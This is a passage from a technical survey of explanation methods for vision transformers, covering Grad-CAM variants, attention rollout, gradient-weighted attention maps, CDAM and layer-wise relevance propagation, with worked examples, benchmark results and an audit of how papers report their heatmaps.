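Even at the usual layer, averaging has a cost. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to $r_{\mathrm{CLS}}$. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for patch $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_i} = a_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\,W_V^{\top}W_O^{\top} g.$$

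Everything after the first factor is the same for all patches, so the gradients differ only in $a_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$, the attention weight from the CLS token to patch $i$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches, which removes this difference. Its map therefore depends on what each patch token contains, but not on how much the CLS token attended to it.

Suppose two patches receive 0.9 and 0.1 of the CLS token's attention. Let each token be a single number, 1 for the first patch and 2 for the second, and let the logit be the attention-weighted sum of the tokens. The first patch contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the logit and the second contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The gradients of the logit with respect to the tokens are 0.9 and 0.1. Grad-CAM multiplies each token by the average gradient, 0.5, which gives the map (0.5, 1). The map highlights the second patch, although the first contributed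 more than four times as much to the logit.

A real block has twelve heads with different attention patterns, and the attention weights also depend on the patches, so the error usually won't be this simple. HiResCAM gives the correct 0.9 and 0.2 in this example, although it did worse than Grad-CAM in Poolpol and colleagues' tests on a transformer.

### Transformers that average their patch tokens

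When a vision transformer averages its patch tokens instead of using a CLS token, every patch token in the last block contributes directly to the output. If a linear layer follows the average, the signed map divides the logit exactly among the patches, as in a ResNet. If the network normalises the tokens before averaging them, this exact split applies to the normalised tokens. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial accordingly targets the final layer normalisation in Swin, which computes attention within local windows and averages its tokens at the end.

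A user can also average the patch tokens of a network that wasn't trained that way. Lin and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to outline objects without detailed labels. As Wall and colleagues describe the results, averaging gave more complete and accurate maps, while the CLS token gave sharper maps that covered less of the object. Averaging is therefore a good choice for outlining objects. It is more doubtful as a way to explain CLIP's score, because CLIP ordinarily computes that score from the CLS token, and the gradient of a score computed from averaged tokens explains a different calculation.

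### One image, 144 maps

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks. With six arrays in each block and two ways to compute the weights, a user can make 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 Grad-CAM maps for one image and one class. This count excludes further choices, such as whether to combine the heads before or after the ReLU when using the attention map or the head output. At least four of the maps from the last block are useless because, by the argument above, they are blank.

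Wall and colleagues computed these maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the network classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted, with low values on the dog and high values on the background. Maps from the middle blocks often located the dog more convincingly than maps from the last block, which could be nearly blank when the weights were averaged over patches.

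Negative token entries may explain some of the inverted maps. Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU to their feature maps, so an activation of zero means that a pattern is absent and a positive activation means that it is present. Token entries can be negative, so zero does not mark the absence of a pattern. If a background token has a large negative entry in a dimension with a negative weight, their product is positive and raises the token's score. The map can then highlight that token even though it contains nothing a person would call evidence for a dog.

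One photograph can't establish which setting is best, and Wall and colleagues don't claim it does. Even a heatmap that convincingly highlighted the dog would show only that the setting can give a plausible result. But the example does show that "we used Grad-CAM on a ViT" is not specific enough to identify a heatmap. An author who tries several settings and publishes the most sensible-looking heatmap has selected for plausibility, perhaps unintentionally.

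### Whether a patch token still describes its patch

All token-based versions of Grad-CAM assign the score of token 57 to patch 57. This is correct only if the information the network used from that token came from that patch.

Early evidence was encouraging. Raghu and colleagues compared tokens from the final block with every patch of the input using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. In networks with a CLS token, interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. The corresponding positions in a ResNet were much less distinct.

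Residual connections seem to be the reason, since they carry each token forward and attention only adds to it. Raghu and colleagues measured which pixels affected a token and found that its own patch mattered far less in the output of attention before the residual addition. This is evidence against using the head output as a feature map. Other explanation methods have also drawn on the finding. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, cites it to justify using tokens from every layer to decide which patches to remove.

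Raghu and colleagues found much weaker localisation in networks that average their patch tokens. A classifier trained on a single token from the last layer did about as well as one trained on all the tokens pooled, which suggests that every token held similar information about the whole image. Averaging lets Grad-CAM split the logit exactly among tokens, but the tokens in these networks also carry the least information about their own patches.

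Grad-CAM also requires more than a token being similar to the right patch. Some of a token's 768 dimensions can describe its own patch well while the dimensions that raise the class score contain information from elsewhere.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in networks with a CLS token. They applied the classification layer, which had been trained on the CLS token, to single patch tokens from the last block. It still classified 75.75% of the images correctly on average, and 80.16% from the best patch position. A random patch often contains only background, so these tokens must have received class information from other parts of the image. They concluded that the last block works like a learned version of global pooling. The normalised input of the last block comes before this mixing, which is another reason to prefer it to the block's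 output.

Mixing can start well before the last block. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) studied patch tokens with abnormally large norms (vector lengths), mostly in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. These tokens appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They were much less useful than ordinary tokens for predicting the patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but they held information about the whole image. The network had apparently stored this information in the tokens of uninformative patches. Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training networks with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can hold the information instead.

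Later work looked for the cause of the large norms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and moves those neurons' activity to an extra token at inference, without retraining. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found an earlier step. In 100 photographs, they identified "rogue" background patches, which received more attention from the CLS token in the last block of a 24-block DINOv2 network than any foreground patch did. The rogue patches had first directed up to 40% of their own attention to the CLS token, at block 15. Their norms rose sharply a few blocks later, and the CLS token began to concentrate its attention on them at around blocks 18 to 20.

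Ma and colleagues then stopped all patches from drawing directly on the CLS token. The average norm of the rogue tokens fell from 523 to 124, while that of ordinary background tokens fell only from 54 to 49. The share of the CLS token's attention going to rogue patches fell from 0.29 to 0.12. Because this was an intervention, the result is good evidence that copying from the CLS token helps cause the problem.

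A Grad-CAM heatmap can mislead when it highlights a patch of empty sky in a photograph of a bird. The CLS token may have taken information about the bird from the sky's token in a late block. But the sky's token may have earlier copied that information from the CLS token, which had gathered it from the bird. In that case, the heatmap would correctly show which token the CLS token drew on, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the network recognised the bird by the sky.

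If Grad-CAM uses the block output, a token with ten times the usual norm can dominate the weighted sum, and rescaling then gives every other patch a low value on the map. Maps computed from the normalised input should be less affected, because layer normalisation removes the difference in norm, but the token's content would still influence them.

It is unclear how often this happens in the networks that people explain with Grad-CAM. Ma and colleagues saw similar patterns in a larger DINOv2 model and in OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, but a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs may behave differently. But the problem does not seem limited to a few extreme tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) reports that training for whole-image recognition spreads class information across patch tokens, and that the CLS token matches foreground patches less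 well in deeper layers. This fits the terrier example, in which the middle blocks gave more convincing maps. Earlier tokens are safer for location, but more layers then separate them from the logit, and Grad-CAM approximates the effect of all those layers with one averaged weight per dimension.

### What researchers report

Because so many maps are possible, readers need authors to say which one they computed. Wall and colleagues checked how often authors do this. On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the CVF archive of computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, or the journal *IEEE Access*, and screened the roughly 550 candidates by hand. They also added earlier works that the selected papers relied on for a transformer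 version of Grad-CAM. The final 175 papers fell into five groups.

| Support given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or cited one that they followed | 26 |
| Cited a transformer adaptation without saying that they used it | 18 |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| Cited nothing | 13 |

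Of the 26 papers in the second group, 13 each introduced a distinct adaptation and the other 13 reused one of these. Six of the adaptations use token features and seven use attention maps. Five don't specify exactly where in the network the features or maps come from.

The token versions of Grad-CAM use substantially different formulas. According to Wall and colleagues, Hao and colleagues stay close to the original, averaging gradients over all the tokens of a video. Ming and colleagues multiply each feature by its own gradient and sum over the channels, which is HiResCAM's formula. Xue and colleagues, who classify lung nodules, average over the embedding dimensions, which gives one weight per token instead of the original's one per channel. They then sum over the tokens. As written, this produces a list of features rather than a map, and they don't explain in detail how they turned it into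 an image.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only for illustration, so a poorly specified map probably did little harm to their main results. Another 23 used it as part of a method, for example to produce a first outline of an object, and 17 used it for quantitative analysis, where an unreported choice of layer can change the findings. Only a few papers dealt with regression.

The audit measures how papers report their use of Grad-CAM, not whether the maps are faithful. A paper that cites only the original method may still have used the package's usual layer and obtained a reasonable map, and a fully documented map can be wrong. The sample also leaves out most medical journals, where heatmaps may matter more as evidence. Wall and colleagues counted relatives of Grad-CAM, such as Score-CAM, and hybrid networks with some convolutional layers, so the problem was not the same in all 175 papers,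 although only 10 used hybrids.

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, account for 54 of the papers. Many of them use cross-attention, where the queries come from the words and the keys and values come from the image patches. The attention map has a row for each word and a column for each patch, but everything the block computes afterwards has one row per word and can't be arranged into a picture. Only the attention map and the normalised image tokens that enter the block keep the image's layout. Each map also belongs to a particular word. When Wall and colleagues gave the BLIP model the caption "A dog on a white bed", different words and layers highlighted different places. In the later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished as their gradients approached zero. The most widely reused of the 13 adaptations, adopted by eight other papers, comes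 from the vision-language model ALBEF and applies gradients directly to attention maps.

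## Weighting attention maps by gradients

Token-based Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the contents of the patch tokens, but a heatmap can also be built from the attention maps. The simplest version uses no gradients. It takes the CLS token's row of the attention map in the last block, averages it over the heads, drops the CLS token's own entry and arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid.

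This raw attention map treats each token in the last block as if it described only its own patch, even though the eleven earlier blocks have already mixed information across tokens.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces attention back through all the blocks to the input. For each block $l$, it averages the attention maps $A_h^{(l)}$ over the $H$ heads and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ blocks:

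$$\hat A^{(l)} = \frac12\Big(\frac1H\sum_h A_h^{(l)}\Big) + \frac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity term represents the residual connection. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the total weight of all paths from input token $j$ to final token $i$, where a path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. The CLS row of $R$ gives the heatmap.

Take a network with two blocks, one head and three tokens, in the order CLS, patch 1, patch 2. Its attention maps are

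$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.2\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first block, patch 1 draws only on patch 2. In the second, the CLS token draws mostly on patch 1. Mixing each map with the identity and multiplying gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4&0.1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2&0.3\\0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

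Raw attention in the last block gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. Rollout gives patch 1 only 0.2 and patch 2 0.3, because half of the CLS token's input from patch 1 had come from patch 2. Without the identity term, patch 2 would get all the weight.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advised caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

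Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection matter equally in every block. Raghu and colleagues' measurements contradict this for vision transformers, where patch tokens in late blocks came mainly through the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to a transformer that predicts a single number. Because of this limitation, it interprets the result as describing how tokens exchange information through attention, not how their contents change.

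Rollout also doesn't use the classifier, so its map is the same for every class. Even in a regression network with one output, where there are no classes to distinguish, rollout can't show whether a region raised or lowered the predicted number.

Finally, attention weights do not measure what the attended tokens contain. If a patch's value vector is zero, the patch adds nothing to the output of that attention step, even if it gets 90% of the attention.

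### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Gradients make the map depend on the class. Backpropagation from the logit $y^c$ gives a gradient for every entry of every attention map:

$$G_h^{(l)}=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_h^{(l)}}$$

A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The gradient $G_{ij}$ is therefore the dot product of $v_j$ with the gradient of the logit with respect to that output. It is positive if increasing $A_{ij}$ would raise the logit. The product $A_{ij}G_{ij}$ estimates how much token $j$ contributes to the logit through the head's output for token $i$, so it takes into account the value vector as well as the attention weight.

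Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, set negative gradients to zero, multiply by the attention weights and average over blocks, heads and the $N$ tokens that do the attending. The score of token $j$ is

$$r_j=\frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l,h,i}A_{h,ij}^{(l)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(G_{h,ij}^{(l)}\big).$$

They clip before adding because they found many entries with almost no attention and a negative gradient, and the sum of these could cancel the few positive entries. They tested this on BERT, a language model, by keeping only the 30% of words with the highest scores in each film review. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.949 with clipping and 0.743 without it, compared with 0.957 on the full text.

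Clipped gradients without the attention weights scored 0.946, so the weights added very little in this test. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient with respect to the attention map as the explanation. Grad-SAM did not do best in every comparison. When Barkan and colleagues removed top-ranked words from news articles, removing the words ranked highest by the CLS token's plain attention did more damage than removing those ranked highest by Grad-SAM.

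Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradients with rollout's multiplication across blocks. Their method, often called TransMM, starts with $R=I$ and updates it at each block, from first to last:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\big(G_h^{(l)}\odot A_h^{(l)}\big),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R$$

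Adding the old $R$ accounts for the residual connection. The heatmap is again the CLS row. Attention weights are never negative, so clipping the product gives the same result as clipping the gradient before multiplying. Grad-SAM and the generic method therefore use the same entries within a block and differ only in how they combine the blocks.

Gradient attention rollout comes from a software package, *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, which presents it as an attempt to improve on rollout. It averages over the heads before clipping:

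$$\hat A^{(l)}\propto I+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1H\sum_h G_h^{(l)}\odot A_h^{(l)}\Big)$$

The package then multiplies the blocks' matrices as in ordinary rollout. The order of averaging and clipping can matter a lot. If one of two heads contributes +0.6 to an entry and the other contributes −0.6, gradient attention rollout averages first and gives 0, while the generic method clips first and gives 0.3.

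| Method | Within a block | Across blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Averages attention over heads | Multiplies, with an identity term |
| Grad-SAM | Clips, then averages over heads and attending tokens | Averages |
| Gradient attention rollout | Averages over heads, then clips | Multiplies, with an identity term |
| Generic attention method | Clips, then averages over heads | Multiplies, with an identity term |

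Software implementations also differ in their settings. The package can discard the lowest attention values. By default, a version in Orobix's *vit explainability* discards 90% of them and uses only four layers to save memory, although its documentation says that using all blocks gives the best "gradcams". A demo on Hugging Face calls the generic method "gradient-weighted attention rollout". As with token-based Grad-CAM, a method's name therefore doesn't reliably identify what is computed.

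### The two-block example with gradients

The three-token example shows what the gradients change if each token is a single number: 0 for CLS, 2 for patch 1 and −0.5 for patch 2. The values are copies of the tokens, and the network has residual connections but no feed-forward layers or normalisation. After two blocks the CLS token is 1, which we use as the logit for "cat", with its negative as the logit for "dog". The table gives the scores of patch 1 and patch 2, in that order, next to their actual contributions when the attention weights stay fixed.

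| | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contributions | 1.6, −0.6 | −1.6, 0.6 |
| Raw attention, last block | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Attention rollout | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.12 |
| Generic attention method | 1.2, 0 | 0, 0.22 |

Both gradient methods highlight the right patch for each class, but the generic method gives patch 2 only 0.22 for "dog" when its contribution was 0.6. Two thirds of that contribution reached the CLS token through patch 1. Patch 1's token as a whole contributed negatively to "dog", so clipping set the step from patch 1 to the CLS token to zero, which removed every path through that step.

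The generic method also multiplies together gradients from different blocks, each of which includes the effect of all later blocks. Multiplying the output by two doubles the terms that involve one block and quadruples the terms that involve two. The rescaled heatmap can therefore change with the units of the output, so a network that predicts age in months could get a different map from an otherwise identical network that predicts it in years. Grad-CAM and Grad-SAM don't have this problem, because multiplying the output by a positive constant multiplies all their scores by the same factor.

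In their own test on ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in order of their score and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The generic method scored 17.3 and rollout 20.1. The generic method's score improved to 16.7 when they explained the correct class instead of the predicted one.

### Class-discriminative attention maps

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, avoid multiplying across blocks by explaining only the last block and the classifier. Their method, CDAM, stops the backward pass at the normalised tokens $z_i$ that enter the last attention layer. It multiplies each token by its gradient and adds up the dimensions:

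$$S_i=\sum_k z_{ik}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_{ik}}$$

This is HiResCAM's formula applied to the usual Grad-CAM layer. Despite its name, CDAM uses token features, and the attention weights enter through the gradient. If those weights are held fixed, $S_i$ is the CLS token's attention to patch $i$ multiplied by the effect of that patch's value vector on the logit. CDAM has no ReLU, so it keeps negative scores, which are evidence against the class.

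Brocki and colleagues observed that patches with zero attention always had a score of zero, but they had no theoretical argument for it. The softmax explains this, because changing a patch's key alters every attention weight in proportion to the attention that patch already receives. If a patch receives no attention, changing its key has no effect on the weights.

They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several objects, using a small vision transformer trained without labels and a linear classifier on top. For the removal score, they blurred pixels once from most to least important and once in reverse, and took the area between the two logit curves. For the class score, they subtracted the result obtained with a heatmap for another object in the same photograph. Higher is better for both scores.

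| Method | Removal score | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| CDAM averaged over 50 noisy copies of the tokens | 827 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| Grad-CAM from the pytorch-grad-cam package | 643 | 681 |
| Generic attention method | 643 | 293 |
| Raw attention | 393 | 0 |

Plain CDAM was slightly worse than Grad-CAM at finding important pixels but somewhat better at separating classes. On 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, the generic method did best on the removal test, so the ranking depends on the images.

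Brocki and colleagues also applied CDAM to a regression transformer that estimated eight properties of lung nodules. In the maps for diameter, the body of the nodule had positive scores. In those for spiculation, the spikes on the nodule's edge usually had positive scores. These maps are plausible, but the examples don't test whether the network used those regions.

### The attention-based "Grad-CAM" baseline

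Many comparisons of transformer explanations include a method labelled "Grad-CAM" that doesn't use token features. It comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, an earlier paper that introduced a method based on relevance propagation. They noted that the patch tokens in a ViT's final output have zero gradients and took the last attention map instead. Their baseline uses the CLS token's attention to the patches as the feature map and treats the heads as channels:

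$$\alpha_h=\frac{1}{196}\sum_i G_{h,\mathrm{CLS},i},\qquad L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\alpha_h A_{h,\mathrm{CLS},i}\Big)$$

Using attention heads as channels gives 12 channels in ViT-Base, instead of the 768 in a token-based map. Averaging the gradients over patches also discards most of the information about what each patch contains. Only the 12 head weights depend on the class, and if they are all negative, the map is blank.

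This baseline did worse than attention without gradients. In the 2020 paper's pixel-masking test, where lower scores are better, it scored 34.1, compared with 24.0 for raw attention and 20.1 for rollout. The same scores appear in the 2021 paper. Chefer and colleagues described the baseline as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM, but the normalised tokens entering the last block have useful gradients.

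This baseline is one of 144 ways of applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer that follow from Wall and colleagues' list of arrays and weightings, so a method that beats it may not beat the others. Brocki and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. Their Grad-CAM, from a package that uses token features, matched the generic method on the removal test and had more than twice its class score.

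### Choosing blocks with a faithfulness check

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, add up maps from several blocks but skip the early ones, which they consider noisy. Within each block, they compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(G_h\odot A_h)$ for every head and give more weight to heads with larger gradients:

$$w_h=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|G_{h,ij}|}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{i,j}|G_{h',ij}|}$$

In FocusViT, Ali and colleagues add the blocks' maps rather than multiply them, because multiplying many small numbers can make the scores vanish. *SkipPLUS* (2024) had already proposed skipping the first few layers, using a rule that Ali and colleagues describe as a midpoint heuristic. FocusViT instead tries different starting blocks on validation images and keeps the one with the best insertion or deletion score. These scores measure how quickly the network's output rises as pixels are added, or falls as they are removed,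 in order of importance.

The formula in the paper uses the gradient of the loss, although the text elsewhere refers to class logits. This changes what the ReLU keeps, since it removes negative values. With an ordinary classification loss, a positive gradient means that more attention would make the correct class less likely, so a literal implementation would keep evidence against the class.

Ali and colleagues tested FocusViT on ViT-Base with five sets of photographs. Their main measure was the correlation between the scores of altered regions and the change in the network's output. FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five sets, but the values ranged only from 0.034 to 0.156, so its scores predicted very little of how the output changed. Grad-CAM's correlations ranged from 0 to 0.029 and rollout's from 0 to 0.046. FocusViT also had an advantage because its starting block was tuned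 with a related test.

### What attention maps leave out

Raw attention and rollout leave out value vectors, feed-forward layers and normalisation. Gradients include their effects, but only for small changes in attention. The generic method still multiplies the maps of successive blocks as if a token's content passed unchanged from one attention step to the next. But the value matrix selects part of that content, normalisation rescales it, and the feed-forward network, which holds about two thirds of the weights in each block of ViT-Base, can add to it or cancel it.

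Adding information about token content seems to help. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, extended the generic method with sparse autoencoders, which break a token into a few active features. Faithfulness correlation improved by between 9.7% and 43.0%, and scores on a pixel-removal test improved by between 1.8% and 10.8%. Neither measure got worse on any dataset. Sula's method still starts from gradients and attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead gives each layer, including the feed-forward and normalisation layers, its own rule for passing the output back.

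## Propagating relevance through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the score a network gives a class and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among the neurons that fed it. When the process reaches the image, every pixel or patch has a share, which the heatmap shows.

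### The rule for one layer

A neuron in a linear layer multiplies each input $a_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products. LRP's basic rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of neuron $j$ in proportion to those products:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose an output neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. The products are 6 and −2, so the output is 4, and this is the relevance to be divided between the inputs. The first input receives 6/4 of it, which is 6, and the second receives −2/4 of it, which is −2, so the two scores add up to 4.

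The formula conserves total relevance from layer to layer because the fractions for each neuron add up to one. A bias complicates this. If the neuron in the example above also has a bias of 1, its output is 5, but the inputs contributed only 4. LRP can assign the remaining 1 to the bias, in which case the heatmap adds up to less than the output. It can also leave the bias out of the denominator and divide all 5 between the inputs, as 7.5 and −2.5. This restores conservation but attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs.

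The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative products nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. The γ-rule enlarges the positive weights by a fraction γ, and the z⁺-rule drops the negative weights altogether. For the neuron without a bias, these rules give different scores with the same total:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
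|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| γ-rule with γ = 0.25 | 5.45 | −1.45 | 4 |
| z⁺-rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Conservation doesn't determine which of these rows is the right explanation. Each rule also implies a reference value for the output, which matters more when the output is a quantity. Activation functions such as ReLU have one input and one output, so LRP passes their relevance through unchanged.

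Grad-CAM, by contrast, stops at one layer, and the values in its map need not sum to any particular value. HiResCAM is closer to LRP because, in a ReLU network without biases, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying each activation by its own gradient, which is what HiResCAM does at its chosen layer. LRP continues to the pixels, so its map is finer, but it needs a sensible rule for every operation along the way.

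### Four operations that cause trouble

A transformer contains several operations that the basic rule was not designed for. The first is the product of attention weights and values, both of which depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so applying the rule to each factor separately gives each a relevance of 2, which doubles the total to 4. Chefer and colleagues proved that this doubling occurs in any matrix product.

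The softmax that produces the attention weights causes a different problem. Its outputs sum to one, so raising one token's score takes attention away from the others. Even if every score is zero, each of $N$ tokens gets a weight of $1/N$, which none of the scores can account for. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a hidden bias.

Layer normalisation changes the total relevance the most. It divides a token by a measure of the token's spread, so doubling the token leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over a token's entries, measures the effect of scaling the whole token, so the sum is close to zero.

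This happens, for example, with a simplified normalisation that divides a token by its length, when the network's output is the first entry of the result. A token of (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is 3/5 = 0.6. The gradients are 0.128 for the first entry and −0.096 for the second, which is negative because raising the second entry increases the length and so lowers the output. Multiplying the gradients by the entries gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

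For real layer normalisation, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much relevance survives:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a common setting, about one millionth of the relevance remains.

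In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, patch tokens entering the last block can affect the output only through layer normalisation. If a user applies HiResCAM to those tokens before normalisation, every patch therefore gets a score of almost exactly zero, and the usual rescaling stretches the tiny remaining values across the full colour range. Grad-CAM avoids this because it multiplies each token by an average gradient instead of the token's own, and CDAM avoids it by using the tokens after normalisation.

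Residual connections preserve the total relevance but can still produce useless scores. Suppose one branch carries 101 and the other −100, giving an output of 1. The basic rule gives the branches relevances of 101 and −100, which add up to 1, but each is about a hundred times the output in magnitude. Chefer and colleagues found that scores of this kind made LRP numerically unstable in transformers.

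### Combining relevance with gradients

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used LRP on a language transformer, but only to find out which attention heads mattered, so it stopped before the input. Chefer and colleagues wanted a heatmap for one chosen class. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, and pass this back through the network. In linear layers, count only the products of input and weight that are positive.
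2. Wherever the network adds or multiplies two computed arrays, rescale their relevances so that together they equal the incoming total. Each array's share is proportional to the absolute value of its own total.
3. In every block, store the relevance $R_h$ of each attention map and the gradient $G_h$ of the class score with respect to that map.
4. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative results to zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection.
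5. Multiply the matrices of all the blocks, and take the CLS token's row as the heatmap.

The fourth and fifth steps are

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I+\frac1H\sum_h\big(G_h^{(l)}\odot R_h^{(l)}\big)^+,\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)},$$

where the superscript + means that negative values become zero.

The rescaling in the second step fixes the doubling in attention by giving half of the relevance to each factor. It also keeps the residual scores small. In the example with branches of 101 and −100, the shares become 101/201 and 100/201, about 0.50 each. The total is still 1, but the branch that lowered the output now has a positive score.

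This method conserves the class score only in an intermediate quantity, not in the finished heatmap, because the fourth step multiplies relevance by a gradient and discards the negative results. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the product approximates an average of squared relevance, which is no longer a share of the output.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base. They masked pixels in 50,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs. These tests compare the method with others available when the paper appeared at a conference in 2021.

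| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels matched to outline (%) | Overlap with outline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance with gradients | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| LRP, stopped at last attention map | 19.6 | 50.5 | 76.3 | 57.9 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 55.4 |
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4 | 40.8 |
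| LRP, continued to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 | 32.9 |

The new method scored best in all four comparisons. Ordinary LRP scored worst in three of them when it propagated relevance all the way back to the pixels, below even the weak attention-based version of Grad-CAM. It did far better when it stopped at the last attention map, so propagating through the earlier layers seems to cause most of the problem. Both LRP versions also produced nearly the same map for every class.

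When Chefer and colleagues masked the most relevant pixels first, their full method scored 17.0, where lower is better. Using only the last block gave 18.0, and using only a block near the input gave 27.3. The last block therefore provided most of the benefit, and accumulating relevance over the others added a modest improvement. Replacing the gradient with the attention map itself gave 18.2.

The team's later generic method, which uses the attention weights in place of LRP relevance, was less than one point worse on this test, even though it doesn't need rules for every layer.

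### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues returned to plain LRP and repaired the two operations that they blamed for its failures. While computing the explanation, they treat the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight on input token $i$ for output token $j$. The method treats layer normalisation the same way, holding its divisor constant. In the simplified example, the token (3, 4) now gets scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

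Adding a few "detach" commands implements both rules by stopping gradients from passing through the attention weights and the normalising factor. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input then gives the LRP scores. This is also faster, at 0.012 seconds per sentence instead of 0.017.

Conservative propagation gets the total right partly by ignoring some of the ways the input affects the output. Raising the second entry of the token lowers the output, but the repaired rule gives that entry a score of zero. Similarly, a patch can matter because its key or query directs attention towards another patch, but the method assigns it no relevance for doing so.

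Ali and colleagues ran tests on text, molecules and handwritten digits, but did not test an ordinary vision transformer. The network received each digit, taken from MNIST, as a graph of small image regions. They started from an empty input, added words or regions in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where a larger area is better.

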